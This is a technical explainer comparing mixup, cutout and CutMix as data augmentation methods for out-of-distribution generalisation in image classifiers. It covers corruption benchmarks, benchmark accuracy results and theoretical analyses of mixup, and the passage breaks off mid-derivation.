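# Data augmentation and out-of-distribution generalisation: mixup, cutout, CutMix and text augmentation compared

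## What is distribution shift, and why might changing the training data guard against it?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies or blends of its training examples. Researchers might flip or crop a photograph, blank out a square of it, average it with another photograph, or replace a word in a sentence with a synonym. The oldest reason for doing this is that labelled examples are scarce and altered copies are easy to make. A more ambitious reason is that more varied training may help a model stay accurate when the data it receives in use differ from the data it learned from. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and they call staying accurate despite it out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

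Researchers usually test a classifier on labelled images set aside from the same collection it was trained on. A low test error is therefore evidence about further images of that kind and little else, so it can hide failures under distribution shift. *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports such failures on ImageNet, a collection of roughly 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Modern classifiers had an error of 22% on the usual test images and 64% on ImageNet-C, which consists of the same test images with noise, blur, fog and similar damage.

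### What ordinary training leaves open

Part of the explanation lies in what training minimises. Let $P$ be the distribution that inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$ come from, let $f$ be the classifier, and let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that grows as the prediction $f(x)$ gets further from $y$. The quantity worth making small is the expected risk,

$$R(f)=\int \ell(f(x),y)\,dP(x,y),$$

but nobody has access to $P$. Ordinary training makes do with the $n$ examples to hand and minimises their average loss:

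$$R_{\text{emp}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out in *mixup* that the sum measures $f$ only at those $n$ points. Two classifiers that agree on every training example have the same empirical risk, even if one behaves sensibly between the examples and the other behaves erratically. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes this as a problem of zero support, because ERM in effect replaces $P$ with $n$ isolated spikes and gives no weight to the space between them. A large network can reduce the sum to almost zero by memorising the examples. Zhang and colleagues mention a network with a million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes.

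In practice, such networks often still do well on ordinary test images, because the architecture and training algorithm favour some functions over others. The architecture and algorithm don't provide any information about inputs unlike the training data, though, and neither would more examples from $P$. If a classifier is used on inputs from a different distribution $Q$, it can fail on those that almost never occur under $P$, even if it has the lowest possible risk under $P$.

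Vicinal risk minimisation (VRM) swaps each spike for a small cloud. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, put a distribution $P_{x_i}$ around each training input and minimise

$$R_{\text{vic}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell(f(x),y_i)\,dP_{x_i}(x).$$

Data augmentation approximates the integral by drawing altered inputs from each cloud and averaging the loss over them. If the clouds have zero width, this reduces to ERM. Sampling from a round Gaussian cloud adds random noise to the input. A cloud stretched in one direction encodes an invariance. For example, shifted and rotated copies of a handwritten character keep its label, so the classifier learns to disregard shifts and rotations. The label $y_i$ stays fixed in this formula, but Zhang and colleagues use a more general version in which the cloud covers labels as well as inputs, which allows blends of two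 classes.

In an early test of the idea, Chapelle and colleagues trained classifiers on 250 handwritten 1s and 250 other digits. Their best version of VRM had an error of 2.54%, compared with 3.34% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. But the test digits came from the same collection as the training digits. They designed VRM to estimate $P$ better, and a better estimate of $P$ protects against a shift only to the extent that the clouds cover the new inputs.

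### Four kinds of shift

A corruption is a synthetic degradation of an image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. A photograph of a dog is still labelled "dog" after computer-generated fog is added. The distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, while $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

A natural shift arises from how the data are collected, without anyone altering the images. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) describes ecologists who identify animals in pictures from fixed camera traps. The training set covers 243 cameras. All the pictures from one camera share nearly the same background, and classifiers are much less accurate on cameras that were absent from training. Each camera is a domain, meaning a source of data with its own characteristics. A hospital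 or a website can also be a domain.

A spurious correlation is an association with the label that holds in the training data but not when the model is used. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the example of chest X-rays, where diagnoses can correlate with the patient's scanning position or even with the font of the text on the image. A network that relies on the font will score well on test images from the same hospitals without learning anything about lungs.

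In label shift, the class proportions $p(y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x|y)$, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Suppose an X-ray shows a pattern 100 times as common among pneumonia patients as among everyone else. A patient with that X-ray has about a 9% chance of pneumonia when prevalence is 0.1%, and about an 84% chance when it is 5%. Lipton and colleagues correct for the shift by estimating the new proportions from the classifier's outputs on unlabelled data and then reweighting the training examples. Flipping or blurring the X-rays would not correct for the change in prevalence.

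Other researchers classify shifts differently. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) treats an unseen camera as the extreme case of a rarely seen one, and *Change is Hard* (2023) separates unequal classes from unequal attributes, such as too few pictures taken at night. Under any of these schemes, real cases can fit more than one category. Hospitals stain their tissue slides in different colours, which is a natural shift, but in the tumour dataset that Gao and colleagues use, stain colour also correlates with the label in the training hospitals. To study such combinations, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 100,000 models on 168 pairs of training and test data. Two shifts together usually reduced performance more than one alone, but when one was much harder than the other, the easier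 one tended to add little difficulty.

### Two neighbouring problems

OOD detection is the task of recognising that an input is unlike the training data, whereas OOD generalisation requires classifying such an input correctly. If a classifier of cats and dogs generalises well, it labels a photo of a dog in fog "dog", while a detector may succeed by flagging the photo as unfamiliar. Neither label is correct for a chest X-ray, so the only useful response is to flag it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore list "unknown unknowns" as a separate line of research from their own work on corruptions.

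Robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly in order to cause a mistake, is separate again. Hendrycks and Dietterich write corruption robustness as an average over a set $C$ of corruptions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

and adversarial robustness as a worst case over all perturbations $\delta$ smaller than some budget $b$:

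$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

A network can perform well on average across small disturbances and still fail badly on the worst one. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites work proving that networks can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. The two kinds of robustness do interact, however. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers soon got around, still made one network much steadier under ordinary small disturbances. Its predictions flipped 41% less often, in relative terms, between successive frames of slowly changing images.

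### How CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C work

Hendrycks and Dietterich built both benchmarks to the same plan. They took the existing test images and wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, so every clean test image has 75 corrupted versions. Some corruptions also vary from image to image. For example, each image gets a different fog pattern.

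The corruptions are for testing only: a network is trained on clean images, optionally with ordinary augmentation such as cropping and mirroring, and then tested on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions because they want to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not trained on, and because earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur does not reliably help with others. They provide four more corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter, for tuning methods. Hendrycks and colleagues followed this rule when they tested AugMix, an augmentation method that mixes several altered versions of one image. They removed every operation that overlapped with the 15 test corruptions, including changes of contrast and brightness.

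Scores on ImageNet-C are easy to misread. For each corruption $c$, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the network's error $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), usually given as a percentage. ResNet-50, a common later network, has an mCE of 76.7, which means that its corruption errors average about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it gets 76.7% of images wrong. On clean images, ResNet-50 has an error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Yet when Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much accuracy each network lost between clean and corrupted images, ResNet-50 scored slightly worse than AlexNet, at 105 against 100. Years of progress on the ordinary test set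 had made classifiers more accurate but left them about as fragile as before. For CIFAR-10-C, researchers generally skip the division by AlexNet's error and report plain average error.

The corruption benchmarks are out of date, at least for the largest models. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a large collection of web images and easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C, so these corruptions are no longer a shift for a model trained on web-scale data. They also designed six stranger distortions, which such models still handle poorly. In a 16-way task, one large model with web-scale pretraining scored 99.8% on clean images, 45.2% when a mosaic of smaller pictures replaced the image and 24.6% when stray image patches covered it. The older corruptions are still a shift for a network trained only on clean CIFAR-10 or ImageNet pictures,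 as in most of the classic comparisons of augmentation methods.

### Two ways for augmentation to help, and what each needs

According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption and consistently improves robustness. The methods are based on two ideas.

Label-preserving augmentation alters the input but keeps the label, which teaches a model to ignore the change by penalising any dependence on what was altered. Cutout, for example, blanks out a square of the image. The alteration must leave the label correct, which turning a 6 upside down does not, because it becomes a 9. It must also be relevant to the shift. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various augmentations, none of them motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred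 images. Geometric changes helped a great deal, because several shifted copies of a picture laid over one another look like a blur, while colour changes did not help at all. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, the closer the nearest augmented sample came to a corruption, the lower the error on that corruption tended to be, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Leaving the exact test corruption out of training therefore protects less against flattering results than it seems to.

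To guard against natural shifts and spurious correlations, augmentation should vary a domain's accidental features but keep its informative ones, as Gao and colleagues show with the camera traps. Some background features are accidents of the camera's position, such as whether two trees or three are in view. Others, such as savanna or rainforest, help to identify the animal anywhere, because wild African elephants do not live in Guatemala. With a limited number of cameras, the accidental features will correlate with species by chance, and neither taking more pictures from the same cameras nor flipping the images will break the correlation. Randomising the whole background breaks it but also removes the habitat. One way to keep the informative features is to paste each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that also recorded its species. Gao and colleagues prove the benefit of this kind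 of augmentation only for linear regression, but in their experiments on three real datasets it improved on the best earlier results by 3.2 to 15.2 percentage points. It requires someone to know beforehand which features are accidental and which are informative.

Blending constrains what the model does between examples, and needs no such knowledge. Mixup averages two images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label according to the area each image fills. Mixup assumes that labels change in proportion as one input turns into another, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog should get a label that is 70% "cat". If a blend looks like a real member of a third class, this assumption is false and the model trains on a wrong label.

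For blending to help on a new distribution, the smoothness it imposes between training examples must also extend to wherever the new inputs lie. Zhang and colleagues measured smoothness at points between CIFAR-10 training images. Their mixup network predicted a class that belonged to neither image less often than one trained without mixup, and its outputs changed more gently. They argue that the same smoothness makes predictions less erratic outside the training examples, but they did not measure this in that experiment. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form about 1.25 billion pairs, and mixup can draw from the line segment between each pair. However, these segments cover very little of the 3,072-dimensional input space, and a picture from an unfamiliar camera has no particular reason to lie near any of them.

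## What do mixup, cutout and CutMix do to an image and its label?

Mixup, cutout and CutMix run during training, after a batch of images is loaded and before it is passed to the network. They don't change the network itself or the test images. Training works through the data in mini-batches, often of 128 images or more, and adjusts the network after each one. One pass through all the training images is an epoch.

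To blend two labels, a program has to write them as numbers. If the classes are dog, cat and horse, the label "dog" becomes (1, 0, 0), which researchers call a one-hot label. A label that is three quarters dog and one quarter cat is (0.75, 0.25, 0). The network outputs a probability $p_c$ for each class $c$, and the usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, compares these probabilities with the label:

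$$\ell(p,y)=-\sum_c y_c\log p_c.$$

The loss on the one-hot label keeps falling as the network's probability for "dog" approaches 1, but the loss on the blended label is lowest when the network outputs 0.75 and 0.25. It grows without limit as either probability approaches 1.

### Mixup

For each mini-batch, mixup goes through four steps:

1. Draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle a copy of the mini-batch, so that each image $x_i$ gets a random partner $x_j$.
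3. Replace each image and its label with the weighted sums

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

4. Compute the loss on $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$, and update the network.

Mixup makes each pixel of the new image a blend of the pixels at that position in two original images. If both images belong to the same class, which happens for about one pair in ten on CIFAR-10, the label stays the same.

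The mixing weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a symmetric Beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$, whose density between 0 and 1 is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. The mean is always one half, and $\alpha$ controls how tightly the draws cluster around it. With $\alpha=1$, every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely. With $\alpha=0.2$, one image has more than 90% of the weight in about two thirds of draws, so the typical blend looks like a single photograph with a faint second one over it. With $\alpha=32$, about 95% of draws fall between 0.38 and 0.62. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, the blending disappears and mixup approaches ordinary training.

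Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes). On ImageNet, they found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy, while large values made the network underfit, so it no longer fitted even the training images well. When $\alpha$ was so large that nearly every training image was an even average of two photographs, a network could still fit the real CIFAR-10 images, but its training error on ImageNet rose a lot. They also tried blending three or more images at a time, which took more computation and gave no further improvement.

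### Cutout

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, set out to imitate objects that are partly hidden behind something else. Their early version erased whichever parts of an image had activated the network most strongly. Erasing a random square worked just as well and was much simpler, so they settled on this procedure:

1. Normalise the images, so that each colour channel averages zero over the training set.
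2. Pick a random pixel as the centre of a square with a fixed side length.
3. Set every pixel inside the square to zero.
4. Leave the label alone.

In symbols, if $M$ is a grid with 0 inside the square and 1 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, then

$$\tilde{x}=M\odot x,\qquad \tilde{y}=y.$$

Zero is the average colour after normalisation, so the blank square has little effect on the overall statistics of the batch.

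Cutout's main setting is the side length of the square, and it has no mixing weight or $\alpha$. DeVries and Taylor chose the side length by holding back a tenth of the training images and measuring accuracy on them. Accuracy rose with the size of the square up to a point, then fell, eventually below that of a network trained without cutout. For images 32 pixels wide, the best side length was 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100. DeVries and Taylor suggest that when there are many similar classes, such as five kinds of tree, the surrounding context is less useful and small details matter more.

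Cutout's square may extend past the edge of the image, which DeVries and Taylor found critical to good results. They think the network needs some examples in which most of the image is visible. Keeping the whole square inside the image but applying it to only half of the images worked about as well.

### CutMix

CutMix fills the hole with part of another training image. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, describe the steps for a mini-batch of images with width $W$ and height $H$:

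1. Shuffle a copy of the mini-batch to give each image $x_A$ a partner $x_B$, and draw $\lambda$ from $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$. They used $\alpha=1$ throughout.
2. Pick a random point as the centre of a rectangle of width $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and height $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, and trim whatever falls outside the image.
3. Replace the pixels of $x_A$ inside the rectangle with the pixels of $x_B$ from the same position.
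4. Reset $\lambda$ to the share of the image that still belongs to $x_A$, and split the label in that proportion.

With $M$ equal to 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside, the result is

$$\tilde{x}=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B.$$

The square roots make the rectangle's area $1-\lambda$ of the image's area before trimming. The reset in the last step is necessary because trimming is common and can remove most of the rectangle.

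### One pair of photographs under all three methods

Suppose mixup combines a photograph of a dog with a photograph of a cat, both 224 pixels square, using $\lambda=0.75$. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the dog picture and 40 in the cat picture, its new brightness is $0.75\times200+0.25\times40=160$. Mixup does the same calculation for every other pixel, so a faint cat appears over the whole dog picture. The label becomes 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat.

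Under CutMix the patch measures $224\times\sqrt{0.25}=112$ pixels on each side and covers 12,544 of the 50,176 pixels, exactly a quarter. The pixel has a brightness of 40 inside the patch and 200 outside it, and the label is again 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat. The patch has this area, and the label these weights, only if the whole patch fits inside the picture, which happens for about a quarter of the possible centres. A patch centred on a corner keeps only a 56-pixel square, so the label becomes roughly 0.94 dog and 0.06 cat.

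Cutout with the same 112-pixel square blanks the pixels inside the square and leaves the brightness outside it at 200. The label stays at 1 for dog, regardless of how much of the dog the square covers.

| | Mixup | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the full image area | yes | no | yes |
| Hides a region | no | yes | yes |
| Mixes the labels | yes | no | yes |
| The example pixel | 160 | 200 outside the square, blank inside | 200 outside the patch, 40 inside |
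| The example label | 0.75 dog, 0.25 cat | 1 dog | 0.75 dog, 0.25 cat |

Yun and colleagues compare the methods on the first three properties. They designed CutMix to have all three because they regarded cutout's blank pixels as wasted training data and mixup's blended images as unnatural. "Uses the full image area" is a slight overstatement for CutMix, because although every pixel of the finished image comes from a real photograph, the covered part of the dog and most of the cat are not used in that training step.

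### Accuracy on ordinary test images

Yun and colleagues trained the same networks with each method for 300 epochs and measured top-1 error, the percentage of test images for which the network's most probable class is wrong. They also used the usual cropping and flipping in every case.

| Top-1 error (%) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-101, ImageNet | PyramidNet-200, CIFAR-100 | PyramidNet-200, CIFAR-10 |
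|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.68 | 21.87 | 16.45 | 3.85 |
| Cutout | 22.93 | 20.72 | 16.53 | 3.10 |
| Mixup | 22.58 | 20.52 | 15.63 | 3.09 |
| CutMix | 21.40 | 20.17 | 14.47 | 2.88 |

CutMix performs best in every column. It improves ResNet-50 by 2.28 points, more than the 1.99-point gap between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters. On ResNet-101, its lead over mixup shrinks to 0.35 points.

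The comparison probably put mixup and cutout at a slight disadvantage. Yun and colleagues used $\alpha=1$ for mixup on ImageNet after also trying 0.5, but they didn't try the range from 0.1 to 0.4 that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Zhang and colleagues had reduced ResNet-50's error to 22.1% with $\alpha=0.2$ and only 200 epochs, from almost the same baseline. That result would narrow CutMix's lead over mixup from 1.2 points to 0.7. On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues used a 16-pixel square for cutout instead of the 8 pixels that DeVries and Taylor had chosen, which may be why cutout didn't help. DeVries and Taylor reduced the CIFAR-100 error of two networks by 0.4 to 0.5 points when they also cropped and mirrored the images. The table also gives the lowest error each network reached during training, so all the errors are slightly optimistic.

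Mixup helps much more when training lasts longer. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, it reduced ResNet-50's error only from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 epochs, but from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200. The extra epochs improved only the network trained with mixup. Larger networks gained more from mixup even after 90 epochs, with ResNet-101's error falling from 22.1% to 21.5%.

The same pattern holds for vision transformers, a newer kind of network that divides an image into small patches and processes them as a sequence. *TreemapMix* (Bassam, Garbers and colleagues, 2026) trained four compact vision transformers on ImageNet, three times each. Compared with augmenting single images only, combining mixup and CutMix for 110 epochs lowered the smallest network's accuracy from 77.9% to 76.2% and raised the largest's from 80.3% to 81.1%. The paper also trained the two smallest networks for 320 epochs.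 The combination then lowered the smallest network's accuracy by only 0.6 points, and it raised the second smallest's by 0.6 points, after lowering it by 0.6 in the shorter training. Mixed images are harder to fit, so they can reduce the accuracy of a small network trained for a short time.

The benefit also depends on the type of network. In *OA-CutMix*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on 200 ImageNet classes. CutMix raised the accuracy of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 74.6% to 83.4%, while mixup raised it to 79.2%. Either method raised ResNet-50 from 86.8% to 87.7%. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 have more assumptions about images built into their design than transformers do, which is probably why augmentation helped ResNet-50 less.

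CutMix did badly in another experiment by Nauen and colleagues, who continued training an already trained ResNet-50 on about 6,700 pictures of aircraft. Accuracy was 86.0% without mixing, 86.8% with mixup and 72.1% with CutMix. The result on pictures of cars was similar. They suggest that the original training may already have included mixup, which would make mixup well suited to the second stage. But the pasted images can't fully explain CutMix's drop, because its accuracy on aircraft recovered to 86.2% when they added a loss term that offsets the competition between the two classes in a mixed label. DeiT-S lost little accuracy with CutMix on aircraft or cars. CutMix is therefore worth testing before relying on it to adapt an existing network to a small dataset.

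### Which parts of the methods matter

Zhang and colleagues tested variants of mixup on CIFAR-10, training each with weak and with strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights that also discourages memorising. Ordinary training had an error of 5.18% at its better setting, and mixup had 4.24%. Blending only images of the same class removed this gain (5.23%), as did blending images from all classes but giving each blend the one-hot label of the image with more weight (5.17%).

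Blending pictures without changing their labels doesn't help here, and softening the labels alone helps only a little. Label smoothing, which moves a small fixed share of every label to the other classes, reached an error of 5.02% at best, and label smoothing on blended pictures reached 4.98%. Blending works when the label changes along with the picture. The choice of partner also matters, since blending each image with one of its 200 nearest neighbours instead of a random image gave an error of 4.98%.

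CutMix depends on its labels in much the same way. On CIFAR-100, the baseline had an error of 16.45% and full CutMix 14.47%. When Yun and colleagues instead gave each composite the one-hot label of whichever image filled more of it, the error rose to 15.89%, which removed most of the gain. Splitting the label evenly between the two classes, whatever their areas, gave 15.17%. In this experiment, an even split therefore keeps about two thirds of CutMix's benefit, and the rest comes from weighting the classes by area.

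The position of the patch mattered more than its size. Fixing the patch at 16 pixels square gave an error of 14.97%, while placing patches mostly near the centre of the image gave 15.95%. Yun and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 4. Every value beat the baseline, and 1 was the best. CutMix therefore seems less sensitive to $\alpha$ than mixup is on ImageNet, though this test used a smaller dataset.

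Area is only a rough measure of how much of an object is visible, because a patch often lands on sky or grass. Nauen and colleagues outlined the objects in ImageNet with a segmentation program and compared the visible object area with the CutMix label. The label weight was off by 21.5 percentage points on average, and in 17% of composites the label gave weight to a class with no visible object. Correcting only the labels, with the CutMix images unchanged, raised average accuracy from 74.0% to 75.9% for transformers and from 75.3% to 76.3% for ResNets, with each average taken over six combinations of network and dataset. The gains were largest for small objects, where the area-based label is least accurate.

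### Where current training recipes use them

CutMix and mixup are still routine in image classification. Both are fast. Nauen and colleagues found that mixing a batch of 128 images took less than a thousandth of a second, against about 0.3 seconds for PuzzleMix, which first computes which parts of each image are important. Bassam and colleagues found that using CutMix and mixup together slowed image loading by under 5%.

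The most common recipe, which goes back to DeiT, sets $\alpha$ to 0.8 for mixup and 1.0 for CutMix. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) treats it as standard. Each image gets only one of the two. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which applies either mixup or CutMix to each mini-batch with equal probability. *Masked Swingers* (2026) uses the same settings to fine-tune networks pretrained on unlabelled images.

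Instead of cutout, these recipes use a close relative, random erasing, with a probability of 0.25. Random erasing fills a random rectangle of the image, usually with noise instead of zeros.

A mixup setting of 0.8 is well above the range that Zhang and colleagues found best for ImageNet in 2017. They conjectured that larger networks would tolerate stronger mixing, and recipes now often train for 300 epochs, which also favours stronger mixing. The value still varies widely between papers. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses 1.0, and *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) uses 0.2 on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes.

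The methods are also used outside transformers and research benchmarks. *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026) uses mixup, CutMix and random erasing to train a non-transformer network, and *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) applies mixup or CutMix to half of the batches when training networks to sort household and medical waste. In its main experiments, however, *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses them for only one of five large "teacher" networks and for the smaller network that learns from it. The other four teachers, three of them older convolutional designs, train without any mixing.

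## What do these changes make a network learn, and when do they teach it something false?

The ablations in the previous section showed that mixup and CutMix lose most or all of their benefit when the label does not change along with the picture. Those experiments did not show what a network learns from pictures it will never have to classify. The answers are most exact for mixup, because its blends are simple weighted sums.

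### Mixup as shrinking plus noise

In every mixup blend, one image has at least half of the weight. Call that image $x_i$, its weight $\theta$ and its partner $x_j$. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, group the blends by their heavier image and work out the average blend in each group. The partner is a random training image, so on average it contributes the mean image $\bar{x}$ and the mean label $\bar{y}$. If $\bar\theta$ is the average of $\theta$, the average blend and its label are

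$$\tilde{x}_i=\bar{x}+\bar\theta(x_i-\bar{x}),\qquad \tilde{y}_i=\bar{y}+\bar\theta(y_i-\bar{y}).$$

Any particular blend differs from this average by a random amount $\delta_i$ in the image and $\varepsilon_i$ in the label, and both have a mean of zero. Mixup therefore amounts to ordinary training on examples pulled towards the mean of the data, with noise added:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{Mixup}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(\tilde{y}_i+\varepsilon_i,\,f(\tilde{x}_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

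This is Theorem 1 of the paper, and it is exact.

With ten classes of equal size and a mixing weight that is uniform between 0 and 1, the larger of the two weights is uniform between 0.5 and 1. So $\bar\theta=0.75$, and each image keeps three quarters of its distance from the mean image. The mean label is 0.1 for every class, so a one-hot label becomes $0.1+0.75\times0.9=0.775$ on the correct class and $0.1-0.75\times0.1=0.025$ on the other nine classes. The code that Carratino and colleagues provide for computing $\bar\theta$ also gives 0.75. At $\alpha=0.2$, a common setting for ImageNet, $\bar\theta$ is about 0.90 and the pull towards the mean is much weaker. As $\alpha$ grows, $\bar\theta$ falls towards one half.

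The change to the average label is the same as label smoothing. Label smoothing on its own gave only a small part of mixup's gain in the CIFAR-10 ablations, so the noise probably matters too. Rearranging the formula of Carratino and colleagues gives

$$\delta_i=(\theta-\bar\theta)(x_i-\bar{x})+(1-\theta)(x_j-\bar{x}).$$

With uniform weights, this noise is large, with a typical size about a third of a typical image's distance from the mean. Unlike Gaussian noise, it moves images only in directions in which training images differ from one another, and it changes the label along with the image, because both changes depend on the same $\theta$ and the same partner.

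If a mixup network has learned from shrunken images, it might do better on shrunken test images. Carratino and colleagues tested this by pulling each test image towards the mean and then reversing the shrinkage in the output. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with $\alpha=0.5$, accuracy rose slightly on ordinary test images, from 77.7% to 77.8%, but fell on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, from 47.6% to 47.2%. On the corrupted CIFAR sets, the correction did worse as the corruption became more severe. Carratino and colleagues note that their theory covers only data from the training distribution.

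### Models that mixup leaves unchanged

Mixup has no effect at all on linear regression with squared error. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, give a short derivation. For a linear model, the error on a blend is the same blend of the two original errors. Averaging the squares over all pairs gives

$$R_{\text{Mixup}}(w)=(1-2c)\,R_{\text{ERM}}(w)+2c\,(\bar{y}-w^{\top}\bar{x})^2,\qquad c=\mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)].$$

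For uniform weights, $c=1/6$, so mixup's loss is two thirds of the ordinary loss plus one third of the square of the average error. A least-squares line with an intercept already has an average error of zero, so the line that minimises the ordinary loss also minimises mixup's.

Hanselle and colleagues prove that this stops being true if cross-entropy replaces the squared error, or if the model is curved in its input. The curve $y=b+wx^2$ shows why curvature matters. With $b=0$ and $w=1$, it passes exactly through the points $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Mixup adds blends of the two outer points, which all have a height of 1, including one at $(0,1)$, directly above the real point. Every blend lies on or above the original curve, so the best fit under mixup is a different curve. Mixup pushes the model towards functions that are straight between examples, and whether this helps depends on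 whether the true function is roughly straight there.

### A penalty on steep slopes

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?*, describe this preference as a penalty. They start from the fact that cross-entropy is linear in the label. The loss for a label of 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat is three quarters of the loss for "dog" plus one quarter of the loss for "cat". On average, mixup would therefore have the same loss if it gave each blend a one-hot label picked at random, "dog" with probability 0.75 and "cat" with probability 0.25. (The ablations tested something different, always picking the class with more weight.)

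Seen this way, mixup keeps the label $y_i$ and moves the image $x_i$ a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the way towards a random training image $r$. An image's label is kept more often when the image has more weight, so $\lambda$ follows $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\alpha)$ instead of $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1$, the image moves a third of the way towards $r$ on average.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues then expand the loss to second order in the size of the move. For losses of the form $h(f(x))-y\,f(x)$, which include cross-entropy, the result is

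$$L^{\text{mix}}\approx L^{\text{std}}+\mathcal{R}_1+\mathcal{R}_2+\mathcal{R}_3,$$

$$\mathcal{R}_2=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h''(f(x_i))\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}(r-x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ measures how fast the network's output changes as the image changes, so $\mathcal{R}_2$ penalises the squared slope of the output in the direction of other training images. With two classes, $h''$ equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class, so the penalty is heaviest on examples where the network is undecided. The other two terms involve the slope and the curvature at each example, multiplied by the network's error on it.

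The expansion assumes that $f$ and $h$ are twice differentiable, and it is accurate only for small moves, because the remainder vanishes only as $1-\lambda$ approaches 0. Uniform mixing produces many large moves. The approximation still did well in small experiments. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a two-layer network on a two-dimensional toy dataset, and the approximate loss stayed close to the real one throughout. Carratino and colleagues independently derived a similar but more complicated expansion. They used it to train LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and closely matched mixup's training and test results, but they had to leave out a curvature term that made training unstable.

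A flatter output should be harder to change with a small disturbance. For logistic regression, Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove a version of this. Their approximate mixup loss is an upper bound on a similar approximation of the loss under attack, for attacks up to a radius proportional to

$$\varepsilon_{\text{mix}}=R\,c_x\,\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda],$$

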